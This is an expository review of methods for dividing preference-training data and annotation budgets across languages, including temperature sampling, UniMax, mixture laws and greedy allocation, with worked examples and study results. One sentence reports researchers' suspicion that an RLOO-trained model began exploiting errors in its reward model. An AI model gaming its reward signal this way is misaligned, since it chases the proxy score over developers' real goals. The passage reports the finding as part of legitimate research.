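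Suppose a developer has 100,000 English pairs, 10,000 Japanese and 1,000 Swahili, and draws 111,000 training examples, enough for one pass through all the pairs. At T = 2, the formula takes the square root of each count, giving about 316, 100 and 32. English therefore gets 316/448 of the draws, or 71%.

| T | English | Japanese | Swahili | Times each Swahili pair comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
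| 2 | 71% | 22% | 7% | 8 |
| 5 | 49% | 31% | 20% | 22 |

At T = 5, Swahili supplies a fifth of the training examples, but these are the same 1,000 pairs, each used about 22 times on average. English gets only 55,000 draws, so at least 45,000 English pairs that the developer has already paid for are never used.

*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists temperatures from 1.43 to 3.33 for five earlier pretrained multilingual models. In the example, T = 3.33 would give Swahili 14% of the draws and repeat each Swahili pair 16 times.

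The temperature changes how unequal the shares are, but not their order. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Anugraha and colleagues used, Polish has twice as many votes as Chinese. At T = 2, Polish would still get 1.4 times as much training. A developer with more users who speak Chinese than Polish would have to set the shares by hand to put Chinese ahead.

### Repeated pairs and the UniMax cap

Repeating pairs is risky because a large model can memorise them. The loss keeps falling as the difference in scores grows, so each pass pushes the preferred answer's score further above the other's, even if the order is already right. The push is strongest for pairs that the model ranks against the label, which include the mislabelled ones.

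If 150 of the 1,000 Swahili labels are wrong, the other 850 should mostly outweigh them in a single pass through the data. After 22 passes, a reward model may have memorized the 150 errors by linking them to names or odd phrases in the text. Those names and phrases could then distort its scores for new answers.

To measure overfitting, Chung and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes at T = 3.33 and tracked the loss on held-out text in Yoruba, the smallest language in their corpus. The largest model clearly overfitted, the middle one overfitted slightly, and the smallest did not obviously overfit until they trained it for longer. If reward models behave the same way, a temperature that works in a small trial could be too high for the final model.

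Their method, UniMax, sets a maximum number of passes, N, and otherwise divides training as evenly as possible. It takes the languages in order, from the smallest dataset to the largest, and repeats three steps:

1. Divide the remaining draws equally among the remaining languages.
2. Give the current language this equal share, or N passes through its data if that is less.
3. Subtract those draws and move to the next language.

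With 111,000 draws and N = 4, an equal share would be 37,000 per language, but Swahili reaches its limit at 4,000. That leaves 107,000 draws, or 53,500 each for Japanese and English. Japanese reaches its limit at 40,000, and English gets the remaining 67,000. The shares are 60% English, 36% Japanese and 4% Swahili. Compared with T = 2, Japanese gets more training and Swahili gets less.

With N = 1, the shares would return to 90%, 9% and 1%, because one pass uses every pair once. To get a more even mix without repeating any pairs, the developer has to train on fewer English pairs. With 21,000 draws, for example, UniMax would take 10,000 English pairs, 10,000 Japanese and 1,000 Swahili.

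The differences between these methods were small in Chung and colleagues' tests. After longer training, their model averaged 83.1 on multilingual question answering with UniMax, 82.8 with T = 3.33 and 81.2 with T = 1. In a separate comparison, caps of one, five and ten passes gave 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8. Raising English's share of training from 1% to 47.7% improved the English score by only about 1%. They attribute the small difference to transfer from the other languages.

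### Preference training in one, five and 23 languages

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues ran the main controlled comparison with preference data. They used Cohere's Aya 23 8B, a model that had been trained to follow instructions in 23 languages but had no preference training.

The researchers machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. One Cohere model answered each prompt directly in its language. Another answered in English, and the researchers translated its answers. A Cohere reward model, rather than human annotators, then ranked the two answers in each pair. It ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so training on these pairs probably taught the model to avoid translated-sounding text, among other things.

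Dang and colleagues built four training sets:

- English only, with 50,000 prompts
- English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each
- All 23 languages, with about 2,200 prompts each
- All 23 languages, with 10,000 prompts each, or 230,000 in total

Every set except the largest has 50,000 examples, so comparing the three smaller sets shows the effect of spreading the same number of examples over more languages.

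The team trained Aya 23 on each set with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and, separately, with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO takes only the prompts from the training set. The model writes two new answers to each prompt during training, and the same reward model scores them in every run.

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answer to that of the original Aya 23. Each language had 200 test prompts. Ties count as neither a win nor a loss, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. Unseen languages are those missing from the preference training.

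| Training set | DPO: English | DPO: all 23 | DPO: unseen | RLOO: English | RLOO: all 23 | RLOO: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 52.0% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 47.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | 50.5% | 43.8% | 43.3% | 55.5% | 54.4% | 54.9% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 44.5% | 47.0% | none | 53.0% | 54.0% | none |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 57.5% | 50.2% | none | 53.0% | 53.4% | none |

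With RLOO, training on five languages instead of one raised the average win rate by 8 points, but expanding from five to 23 added nothing. The 18 languages missing from the five-language mix improved as much as the average. With DPO, five languages were hardly better than one, and the average rose only when the preference pairs covered all 23.

The averages imply a win rate on the five trained languages of about 46% with DPO and 53% with RLOO, compared with 43% and 55% on the 18 unseen ones. Preference training in a language therefore gave it little or no advantage over the languages left out. But those 18 languages were unseen only in preference training, because Aya 23 had already learned to follow instructions in all of them.

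The DPO results are more relevant to an annotation budget, because DPO learns from the labels in each language. With DPO, the English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5% as the English share of the 50,000 prompts dropped from 100% to about 4%.

The number of English pairs seems to matter more than their share. The five-language set and the largest set both have 10,000 English prompts, but English makes up 20% of the first and 4% of the second. With DPO, the English win rate was 50.5% with the five-language set and 57.5% with the largest. The other four languages in the five-language set also had 10,000 prompts each in both sets, and their average win rate rose from about 44% to 51%. Longer training may explain some of these gains, because two passes through 230,000 prompts take 4.6 times as many steps as two passes through 50,000.

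The larger set did not help RLOO. Performance dropped sharply after half a pass through the data, and the table shows the best result before the drop. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had started to exploit errors in the reward model, which could now occur in more languages and on more prompts. If so, a better reward model would have helped more than additional prompts, and collecting native judgements is one way to improve it.

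The best number of languages also depended on the task. In a summarisation test covering 15 languages, RLOO's win rate rose from 58.0% with English to 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with 23, all with 50,000 prompts.

Dang and colleagues compared only a few mixes, since one run could take five days on a machine with eight Nvidia H100s. Every multilingual set had equal shares of each language, so the study doesn't show whether half English and half other languages would have been better. The English–Japanese mix that worked well at Preferred Networks doesn't answer this either, because it covers only two languages. The study's test prompts were translations that avoided culturally specific subjects, where native data should matter most.

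### Transfer with automatically checked rewards

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison of training languages. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a problem and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A program checks whether each answer is correct, so the method needs no preference pairs or reward model.

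The team trained nine models, with up to eight billion parameters, on 62 kinds of puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar fields. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages, and once more on all 11 in equal shares. They tested every version in every language. Averaging over the nine models gives a matrix of accuracy gains, with a row for each training language and a column for each test language.

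The next table gives part of this matrix as shares of the gain from training in the test language itself.

| Test language | Gain from training in that language | English-only training | Training in all 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 points | 100% | 92% |
| German | 26.4 | 87% | 91% |
| French | 25.6 | 85% | 91% |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 75% | 84% |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 74% | 78% |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 61% | 72% |
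| Swahili | 32.2 | 54% | 64% |

Every run used 32,000 prompts, so each language in the mixed run had only about 2,900. The mixed run still achieved most of the gain and beat English-only training in every language except English. Because the program can generate new puzzles without limit, Swahili could have an equal share without repeating any. With preference data, a developer would have to buy more Swahili examples or repeat the ones it had.

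A good substitute language can make target-language data almost unnecessary. Training in Spanish raised French accuracy by 24.6 points, compared with 25.6 from training in French. But Swahili had no such substitute. Training in Telugu, the best other language, raised Swahili accuracy by 20.5 points, compared with 32.2 from training in Swahili.

Spanish was a better single choice than English. It raised accuracy in the other ten languages by an average of 22.8 points, compared with 21.2 for English.

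These averages don't show some large losses. On difficult mathematics problems that were not part of the training, several models became much worse when their training included no English prompts. English-only training mostly prevented this, and the mixed run did so less reliably. A developer that cuts English to a small share should therefore test for losses on other tasks as well as gains in the languages it adds. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some results may be due to chance.

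The experiment measures how mathematical skill transfers between languages, not how preferences do. Mathematics answers are right or wrong in any language, and training also rewarded the models for reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language. Both probably make transfer easier, so the percentages are at best a guide for mathematics pairs.

### Mixture laws from pretraining

A mixture law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the mixing ratio of its training data. After fitting one to a few training runs, a developer can compare thousands of ratios without training a model on each.

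Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted such a law to 774 pretraining experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It converts data in every language into an equivalent amount of data in the target language:

effective data = D_target + τ_1·D_1 + τ_2·D_2 + … + τ_other·D_other

D_1 and D_2 are the amounts of data in particular source languages, D_other is the amount of all other data, and each τ is a transfer weight. The law predicts that loss falls as a power law in effective data.

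The learning curve's constant n0 plays the same role for preference pairs. To use invented weights, if one English pair were worth 0.02 Swahili pairs and one Japanese pair 0.03, then 100,000 English and 10,000 Japanese pairs would give Swahili an n0 of 2,300. Adding Swahili's own 1,000 pairs would bring the total to the equivalent of 3,300 Swahili pairs. A mixture law could in this way replace a separate n0 for each language with one table of weights.

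ATLAS also discounts repeated data. If a language has U unique examples and training draws D of them, with D larger than U, they count as

U·[1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With an invented λ of 0.5, four passes through 1,000 Swahili pairs would be worth about 2,550 new pairs, and 22 passes would be worth 3,000. The last 18 passes would add only 450. This value levels off but never falls, so the formula can't represent the kind of overfitting that Chung and colleagues saw in Yoruba.

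To find out which languages help each other, Longpre and colleagues produced a matrix of transfer scores for 38 languages. They compared a model trained on the target language alone with one trained half on the target and half on a source language. The score is

transfer score = 2 − (training the two-language model needs) / (training the one-language model needs)

where both models have to reach the same loss on the target. If the two-language model needs twice as much training, it has seen the same amount of target data and the source has contributed nothing, so the score is 0. If it needs 1.5 times as much, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the source language got in the way.

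The team measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of the 1,444 from other training results. In a 30-language portion of the matrix, English was among the five best sources for 19 languages. Languages with the same script or family usually helped each other more. This differs from Wu and colleagues' finding that language similarity did little to predict transfer between reward models. Shared words clearly help with predicting text but may matter less for judging answers.

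How much one language's data helps another is also a poor predictor of how much the second helps the first. Across all pairs, the scores for the two directions had a correlation of −0.11. A developer therefore can't assume that Japanese data will help Chinese just because Chinese data helps Japanese.

Scores for pairs of languages can miss overlap between sources. If a model learns much the same things from Spanish and Portuguese, adding both will help less than their separate scores suggest. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each language's credit is the average amount it lowers the loss when added to each possible combination of the others.

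For example, suppose English data alone lowers the loss on Swahili by 0.4, Swahili data alone lowers it by 1.0, and the two together lower it by 1.1. English contributes 0.4 when added first and 0.1 when added after Swahili, so its credit is the average, 0.25. Swahili contributes 1.0 when added first and 0.7 when added second, so its credit is 0.85, and the two credits add up to the full 1.1.

Cao and colleagues rescale the credits so that the largest is 1, using e^(credit − largest credit). English then has a weight of 0.55 for Swahili. They multiply each language's mixing ratio by its weight and add the results to get Θ, the mix's total support for the target language:

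predicted loss = (loss predicted from model size and amount of data)·Θ^(−γ)

A mix of 90% English and 10% Swahili has a Θ of 0.59, and an even mix has 0.77. The constant γ, fitted separately for each target language, determines how much this difference matters. To choose a mixing ratio for several languages, the developer weights each language by importance and finds the ratio with the lowest weighted loss.

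Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model on every combination of languages, or 1,023 models for ten languages. Cao and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one training run. They also found that the values barely changed between models with 50 million and 243 million parameters, so a developer could estimate them on a small model to save compute.

However, the formula has no term for repetition. For Swahili alone, Θ is highest when all the training data is in Swahili, even if the developer has only 1,000 pairs to repeat.

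### The cost of adding more languages

If total training stays fixed, every added language takes examples away from the others. A model also has limited capacity, so its quality drops as it covers more languages, an effect researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues found a mild version of this effect. They estimate that a model covering four times as many languages needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much total data to maintain its performance. That is 32% less data per language, because training on one language also helps with others.

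In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) kept English at 40% of the training data and found that increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400 did almost no harm to English. When the other languages' shares followed the available data, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature sampling, which gives rare languages more weight, it rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. These results are compatible with those of Longpre and colleagues, because that study gave every language an equal share, which shrinks as the number of languages grows.

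Foroutan and colleagues also tested the effect of English's share separately from the amount of data in other languages. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), the loss in other languages stayed fairly stable until English passed about 40%, then rose. When they fixed the non-English data at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, even a 60% English share did no harm. This suggests that a large English share is a problem mainly when it displaces other data. A developer that already owns 100,000 English pairs could therefore keep them all and train for longer, provided the smaller languages have enough pairs.

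In training sets for Slavic languages and for languages written in Cyrillic, including Russian worked about as well as including English until the included language took up more than half of the data, after which Russian was slightly better. Combining the two gave the lowest loss. Introducing the languages in stages instead of all at once made no difference to the final loss in other languages.

### Measurements a reward-model law would need

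These laws predict how well a model continues text, so none of them can yet be used to set a mixing ratio for preference data. A developer would first have to fit one to the reward model's accuracy or loss on held-out native preference pairs in each language.

The transfer weights would also need to be remeasured in both directions, by training reward models with different amounts of data from each source language. Ideally, the same annotation team would label all the data using the same instructions. If different vendors supplied parts of the dataset, as they did for Wang and colleagues, differences between vendors could appear in the fitted law as differences between languages.

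Language weights from a small reward model may not hold for a larger one. Cao and colleagues found encouraging stability, but Hong and colleagues measured an advantage of English pairs over translated ones that mostly disappeared in a larger model.

The effect of repetition is easier to measure. A developer could train on the same 1,000 Swahili pairs for one, two, four, eight and 16 passes, keeping the English and Japanese data fixed, and see when accuracy on new Swahili pairs stops rising. That number of passes could then be used as the UniMax cap. The developer should repeat the test on the largest base model it plans to use, because larger models overfit sooner in pretraining.

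A developer with only a few languages may not need a law. Pooled training took Lin and colleagues eight hours per run, so at that rate the developer could try a dozen mixing ratios in four days and keep the one with the best accuracy on native pairs. A law would be more useful with 23 languages, which have far too many possible ratios to try. Before relying on a law, the developer should check that it correctly predicts the accuracy of a few mixes that were not used to fit it.

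## How can the split be computed from measured transfer?

A developer can compute a split by measuring how much each language's data raises accuracy in every other language, then searching for the one that best serves its goal. In the most direct test of this method on an annotation budget, the computed split was close to even and performed about as well as an even one. The choice of goal can change the split much more than the measurements do.

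### Four goals and whom they favour

The simplest goal is to maximize average accuracy over all languages. Each dollar then goes where it adds the most accuracy, which favours languages that are cheap to annotate or quick to improve.

A developer can instead weight each language by its number of speakers. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, use the weights

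w_l = n_l^τ / (n_1^τ + n_2^τ + … + n_L^τ)

where n_l is the number of people who speak language l and τ is an exponent that the developer chooses. At τ = 0 every language counts equally, and at τ = 1 every speaker does. In India, Hindi has about 692 million speakers and Malayalam 36 million, so Hindi counts 19 times as much at τ = 1 and about four times as much at τ = 0.5. A high τ favours people who speak large languages and can leave a small language with almost no influence on the split.

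Another option is to maximise the lowest accuracy. This favours speakers of whichever language is furthest behind, however expensive it is to improve.

A developer can also aim for low inequality, using the Gini coefficient that economists apply to incomes. With the accuracies y_1 to y_L in ascending order,

G = (L + 1 − 2·(L·y_1 + (L − 1)·y_2 + … + 1·y_L) / (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_L)) / L

The Gini coefficient G is 0 when all accuracies are equal and approaches 1 when a single language has all the accuracy. Two languages at 90% and 60% have a G of 0.10, and two at 78% and 70% have a G of 0.03. Aiming for a low G favours the weaker languages, but a developer can also lower G by making the better ones worse. Two languages at 50% have a perfect G of 0, even though the reward model does no better than chance. A developer therefore needs a second goal alongside G, and Khanuja and colleagues use the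 speaker-weighted score.

Languages without a test set can distort the coefficient. Khanuja and colleagues computed it over 23 languages and counted a language with no test as a zero. Only four of the 23 had a question-answering test, so equal scores in those four would give 1 − 4/23, or 0.83, the value they report for their best models. Across the tested languages alone, their coefficients were below 0.18 on every task, so the high figures mostly reflect how many languages lack a test.

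### The condition for the best split

Suppose the goal is a weighted sum of accuracies, with weight w_t for each target language t. A pair in source language s costs c_s and may raise accuracy in several targets. Its weighted gain per unit of money is

g_s = (w_1·∂A_1/∂x_s + w_2·∂A_2/∂x_s + … + w_L·∂A_L/∂x_s) / c_s

where ∂A_t/∂x_s is the accuracy that one more pair in s adds in t. If g_s were higher for Finnish than for Tamil, moving a little money from Tamil to Finnish would raise the total. At the best split no such move helps, so g_s is the same in every language that receives money and no higher in any language that receives none. The same reasoning gave the cheapest mix of translated and manual data.

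Without transfer, a pair raises accuracy only in its own language. If x_l pairs add a_l·x_l^α to accuracy, the condition is that

w_l·a_l·α·x_l^(α−1) / c_l

has the same value in every language, and solving for x_l gives

x_l proportional to (w_l·a_l / c_l)^(1/(1−α))

In an invented example, languages A, B and C start from the same accuracy and their pairs cost the same. The exponent α is 0.3, the values of a are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the developer can afford 10,000 pairs. With equal weights, the formula raises each a to the power 1.43, giving 0.37, 1 and 1.78. Dividing the 10,000 pairs in those proportions gives A 1,177, B 3,168 and C 5,655. The table compares this with an even split and with the best splits for two other goals.

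| Split | Pairs in A, B, C | Gain in A, B, C (points) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1,177, 3,168, 5,655 | 4.2, 11.2, 20.0 | 11.8 |
| Even split | 3,333 each | 5.7, 11.4, 17.1 | 11.4 |
| Highest speaker-weighted average, if A has eight times as many speakers as B or C | 7,224, 997, 1,779 | 7.2, 7.9, 14.2 | 9.8 |
| Highest accuracy in the worst language | 8,890, 882, 228 | 7.6 each | 7.6 |

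The even split's average accuracy is only 0.4 points below the best possible. Changing the goal matters far more. Language A is the slowest to improve, so it receives 12% of the pairs when the goal is average accuracy and 89% when the goal is the worst language's accuracy. Focusing on the worst language gives up about a third of the average gain and brings the Gini coefficient to zero.

The best split also depends on prices. If a pair in C costs three times as much as one in A or B and total spending stays the same, the best average comes from about 1,494 pairs in A, 4,023 in B and 1,494 in C. C receives roughly a quarter as many pairs as before, but its share of the money falls only from 57% to 45%.

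### Why the even split comes so close

At the best split, the last pair adds the same amount in each of the three languages, about 0.001 points. Moving 100 pairs from C to A therefore lowers the average by only about 0.001 points, because those pairs add nearly as much in A as they did in C. Moving 1,000 pairs lowers it by 0.1 points, because the gains per pair in the two languages then differ more. Small errors in the split barely affect the average, and even a large one may be tolerable.

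Leaving a language out is much worse. If C received nothing and the developer divided the 10,000 pairs optimally between A and B, the average gain would fall from 11.8 points to 6.6. The even split's performance also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With α = 0.3, it achieves 97% of the best possible gain. With α = 0.8, it achieves only 81%, because later pairs add nearly as much as early ones and concentrating the budget produces a larger gain.

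Buying the same number of pairs in every language is also a poor choice when prices differ widely. The next table uses the earlier labour costs for four languages, which range from $0.55 for a Tamil pair to $3.10 for a Korean one. It assumes a budget of $10,000, equal weights and the same learning curve for every language, with a = 1 and α = 0.3.

| | Best split | Equal money | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
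| Tamil pairs | 6,410 | 4,545 | 1,351 |
| Gujarati pairs | 4,120 | 3,333 | 1,351 |
| Finnish pairs | 570 | 833 | 1,351 |
| Korean pairs | 540 | 806 | 1,351 |
| Average gain | 9.8 points | 9.7 points | 8.7 points |

Giving each language $2,500 is almost as good as the computed optimum, while buying the same number of pairs in each loses more than a point. A developer who knows the prices but not the learning curves would do better to divide the money evenly than the pairs.

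The flat optimum also appears in real data. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) studied groups within a population instead of languages. In five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions from older and younger patients and book reviews in two genres, they varied the mix of two groups while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Overall error hardly changed across the middle of the range, but in an image dataset it rose sharply once one group's share fell below 10% or passed 80%. Error within each group varied much more. A developer can therefore often help a particular language without much harm to the average.

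Rolf and colleagues also tried giving a small group more weight during training instead of collecting more data from it. This helped most when the group was very small, but it helped less than balancing the dataset better. Repeating a language's preference pairs more often during training is similar, so it probably can't make up for a badly divided budget either.

### How the curve's shape changes the split

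The formula with x^α cannot hold forever, because accuracy would eventually pass 100%. Rolf and colleagues model the error in each group instead:

error_g = σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, n is the total from all groups, and δ_g is the error that no amount of data removes. σ_g and τ_g set how much the group's own data and the total matter, respectively. If the exponents are the same for every group, the best share of the examples for a group is provably proportional to (w_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where w_g is the group's share of the population.

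The middle term has dropped out because it represents the help that a group gets from all the data together, which is the same for every split of a fixed total. So transfer affects the split only if preference pairs in some languages help the other languages more than pairs in others do, for example if English pairs help more than Finnish ones.

The two formulas give small languages different shares of the budget. Suppose two languages are identical except that one has 90% of the speakers and the other has 10%. With exponents of 0.3 in both formulas, the x^α version gives the smaller language 4% of the pairs and the error version gives it 16%. Accuracy rises more and more slowly in both, so a small pilot might not show which one fits better. The error version is the safer choice for large budgets because its accuracy levels off, as it does in the learning curve with the constant n0.

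With that learning curve, the split is easy to compute when languages have the same prices, weights and curves and differ only in n0, the value of transfer measured in native pairs. The developer should first buy pairs for the language with the lowest n0, until its total of bought and transferred pairs equals the next-lowest n0. It then buys equally for both languages, and adds each further language when their totals reach its n0.

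The earlier invented example had n0 values of 250, 1,000 and 4,000. With 2,000 pairs to buy, the level rises to 1,625, so the first language gets 1,375 pairs, the second 625 and the third none. With 10,000 pairs, the level rises to about 5,083, and the purchases are about 4,833, 4,083 and 1,083. An even split would lose about 0.5 points of average accuracy with the smaller budget and 0.1 with the larger one. A careful split therefore helps developers with small budgets most, but they are also the least able to afford the measurements it requires.

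This calculation treats n0 as fixed, but buying English pairs raises it in other languages. Suppose a developer covers only English and Finnish, with equal weights and a gain of x^0.3 in each. An English pair is worth 0.3 of a Finnish pair for Finnish, and a Finnish pair is worth 0.05 of an English pair for English. If the prices are equal, the best split of 10,000 pairs is about 7,360 English and 2,640 Finnish. If a Finnish pair costs more than about 1.4 times as much as an English one, buying no Finnish pairs gives the highest average gain. A developer who cared about the worse-served language would still buy some.

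### 4,500 annotations in one, three or all languages

Debnath and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed budget in a controlled experiment on question answering. In *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems* (Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues, 2021), the model is mBERT, the small multilingual model from the study of translated and manual data, and its task is again to mark the answer in a passage. They first trained it on a large English dataset and on machine translations of that dataset. They then added 4,500 examples from TyDi QA, which contains questions written in each language, and spent them in three ways:

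- All 4,500 on one language, repeated for seven languages.
- 1,500 on each of three languages, repeated for seven random choices.
- 500 on every language.

The paper describes the third option as covering eight languages, but 4,500 examples at 500 per language makes nine. The ninth was presumably Korean, which the team left out of the results because of a text-encoding problem.

The table gives average F1 scores for the seven languages other than English. The spread is the standard deviation across languages, which Debnath and colleagues calculated after averaging the runs. Averaging the runs first hides some of the inequality within each run, so the last column gives the gap between the best and worst language in a typical run, calculated from their full results.

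| Where the examples went | Average F1 | Spread | Gap in a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 72.3 | 5.3 | 23 points |
| Three languages | 74.5 | 6.3 | 23 points |
| All languages | 78.7 | 3.9 | 11 points |

The even split was better on average, and its scores were more equal across languages. It came within 1.2 points of models that had 4,500 examples in the test language itself. An even split of only 900 examples, 100 per language, with no translations averaged 71.7, nearly as high as 4,500 examples in one language plus the translations.

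Much of the difference comes from Telugu, the language that English data helped least. It scored 44.6 with English training alone. The three-language runs that included Telugu averaged 76.1, and those without it averaged 73.4. Telugu scored about 77 in the first group and 52 in the second, which is enough to explain the whole difference in the averages. The combination of Bengali, Russian and Telugu had a gap of only 7 points between its best and worst languages, smaller than the even split's, but its average was 3 points lower.

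These results support covering the languages that benefit least from transfer. They are weaker evidence for an exactly equal split, because Debnath and colleagues chose the sets of three at random and never tried an uneven split over all the languages. A developer who bought 1,000 examples in Telugu and fewer in the other languages might have done even better.

The team also estimated what the money spent on TyDi QA could have bought instead. The dataset has about 87,000 annotated examples in nine languages. With 500 training examples per language and the same standard of testing, the same money could have covered at least 19 languages. They expect an average score of about 78 across all 19, compared with about 74 if the extra ten had to rely on transfer.

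### Greedy allocation from fitted curves

Khanuja and colleagues used measured transfer to calculate a split. Their task was named-entity recognition, in which a model finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The developer could buy examples in seven source languages (Bengali, English, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Urdu) and wanted good results in ten target languages, the same seven plus Gujarati, Punjabi and Telugu. The researchers tested two models, XLM-R, which covers more than 100 languages, and MuRIL, which specialises in Indian ones.

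The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on one source language at a time, and test it on all ten targets after every 320 examples.
2. For each combination of source and target, fit a curve of the form a − b·x^(−c) to the scores, where x is the number of examples.
3. For each source language, use the curves to predict how much one more example would raise the speaker-weighted score and lower the Gini coefficient, and add the two improvements.
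4. Assign the example to the language with the largest total, then return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

This kind of method is called greedy because it takes the best next step without planning ahead. With seven sources and ten targets, it needs 70 curves for each model.

The curves for Urdu in MuRIL show what such measurements look like. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Training language | Fitted score in Urdu |
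|---|---|
| Urdu | 1.0 − 42.2·x^(−0.6) |
| Bengali | 0.6 − 11.3·x^(−0.5) |
| Marathi | 4.3 − 6.1·x^(−0.1) |

The first number in each formula is the model's predicted score with unlimited data. This is 0.6 for Bengali data, a perfect score for Urdu, and 4.3 for Marathi, which is impossible. The Marathi curve fits the measured scores fairly well, so the error appears only when the curve is extended far beyond them.

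The allocations were close to even. These are the ones for MuRIL with languages weighted by speakers:

| Source language | Budget of 1,000 | Budget of 5,000 | Budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 142 | 744 | 1,308 |
| English | 136 | 644 | 1,488 |
| Hindi | 152 | 761 | 1,396 |
| Malayalam | 143 | 772 | 1,406 |
| Marathi | 148 | 747 | 1,416 |
| Tamil | 157 | 848 | 1,441 |
| Urdu | 122 | 484 | 1,545 |
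| Even split | 143 | 714 | 1,429 |

Urdu received the smallest allocation when the total budget was 5,000 examples and the largest when it was 10,000. Hindi accounts for half of the speakers of the ten target languages, yet it received little more than an equal share. Weighting every language equally only reduced its allocation from 761 to 749 at the 5,000 budget. Presumably examples in the other languages also raised the Hindi score, so Hindi's high weight made those examples more valuable too.

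The next table gives the speaker-weighted scores after training on each split. The highest possible score is about 89, because the 13 languages without a test count as zero. The Hindi dataset had only 5,000 examples.

| Budget | Model | English only | Hindi only | Even split | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | XLM-R | 54.0 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| 1,000 | MuRIL | 60.4 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
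| 5,000 | XLM-R | 59.4 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | MuRIL | 65.4 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| 10,000 | XLM-R | 59.0 | none | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 10,000 | MuRIL | 70.5 | none | 79.6 | 79.9 |

Khanuja and colleagues claim that the greedy method scored higher in five of the six cases. Compared with giving each language the same number of examples, however, their figures show it scoring higher in three cases, the same in one and lower in two. No difference is larger than 0.5 points and the Gini coefficients are identical in all six cases, so the greedy method brought no clear benefit over an even split.

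Both methods were far better than English alone. Spreading 1,000 examples over seven languages scored higher than using 10,000 English examples, by about 6 points with XLM-R and 3 with MuRIL. Hindi alone was also much better than English, and it narrowly beat the even split with XLM-R and the smallest budget. Hindi's result is less surprising given that half of the speakers counted speak Hindi.

The method has weaknesses that could explain why it didn't do better. Each curve describes a model trained on one source language, and the algorithm considers each source separately. If Hindi and Marathi examples teach the model the same thing, the algorithm counts the benefit twice. The measurements also come from training runs in progress, and a model that has seen 960 examples halfway through a run may score differently from one that has finished training on 960. Measuring this way requires only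 seven runs per model, but it makes the curves less reliable.

### Computed mixes in pretraining

A more elaborate calculation did beat an even split in pretraining. Cao and colleagues used their Shapley-value law to choose a mix of ten languages, then trained a 243-million-parameter model on that mix and others. The total loss across the ten languages was 24.11 with the law's mix and 24.44 with equal shares, a difference of 1.4%.

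They also tried four other methods that fit a formula to training results. All four did worse than the even split, with total losses between 24.75 and 25.54, so splitting the data by a poor model of transfer can be worse than splitting it evenly. One was the ATLAS law from Longpre and colleagues, which might have done better if its own developers had applied it. Another assumes that languages from different families don't help each other. Cao and colleagues showed that this is wrong by keeping Chinese at half of the training data and swapping the shares of Japanese and Spanish. Japanese helped Chinese much more than Spanish did, although neither is in the same language family as Chinese.

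The mix given by the law depended heavily on the goal. Minimizing average loss over ten languages gave 26% English. The other goal was the highest average score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, in English, German, French, Spanish and Croatian. That gave 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and almost nothing else. The resulting model averaged 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares. The five-language average doesn't show whether German or Spanish speakers were worse off.

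### Applying the method to preference pairs

None of these studies computed a split for preference data, and Dang and colleagues tried only equal shares in their multilingual preference training.

The question-answering and named-entity results come from XLM-R and MuRIL, encoder models that label text but don't write it. Each takes up about two gigabytes, far less than current reward models. An English-trained reward model already averages 88% on translated tests in 23 languages, so spreading the budget across languages has less room to improve the average than it had in Khanuja and colleagues' experiments. It could still help a lot in chat, where transfer is weakest.

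The older tasks also have fixed answers. Annotators will rarely disagree that Mumbai is a place name, whether the sentence is in Tamil or Hindi. Preference labels are noisier, and annotators in different countries may follow different standards. Wang and colleagues found that combining datasets can even make a reward model worse. The greedy method could not have predicted this, because it adds up gains from separate curves and cannot represent conflicts between datasets.

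Measuring the curves is a greater obstacle. Khanuja and colleagues already had thousands of labelled examples, including 5,000 in Hindi and 20,000 in English, and used them to work out how to spend a budget that could be as small as 1,000. A developer starting to collect Finnish and Tamil preferences has no such data, and buying enough to fit good curves could use up most of the budget.

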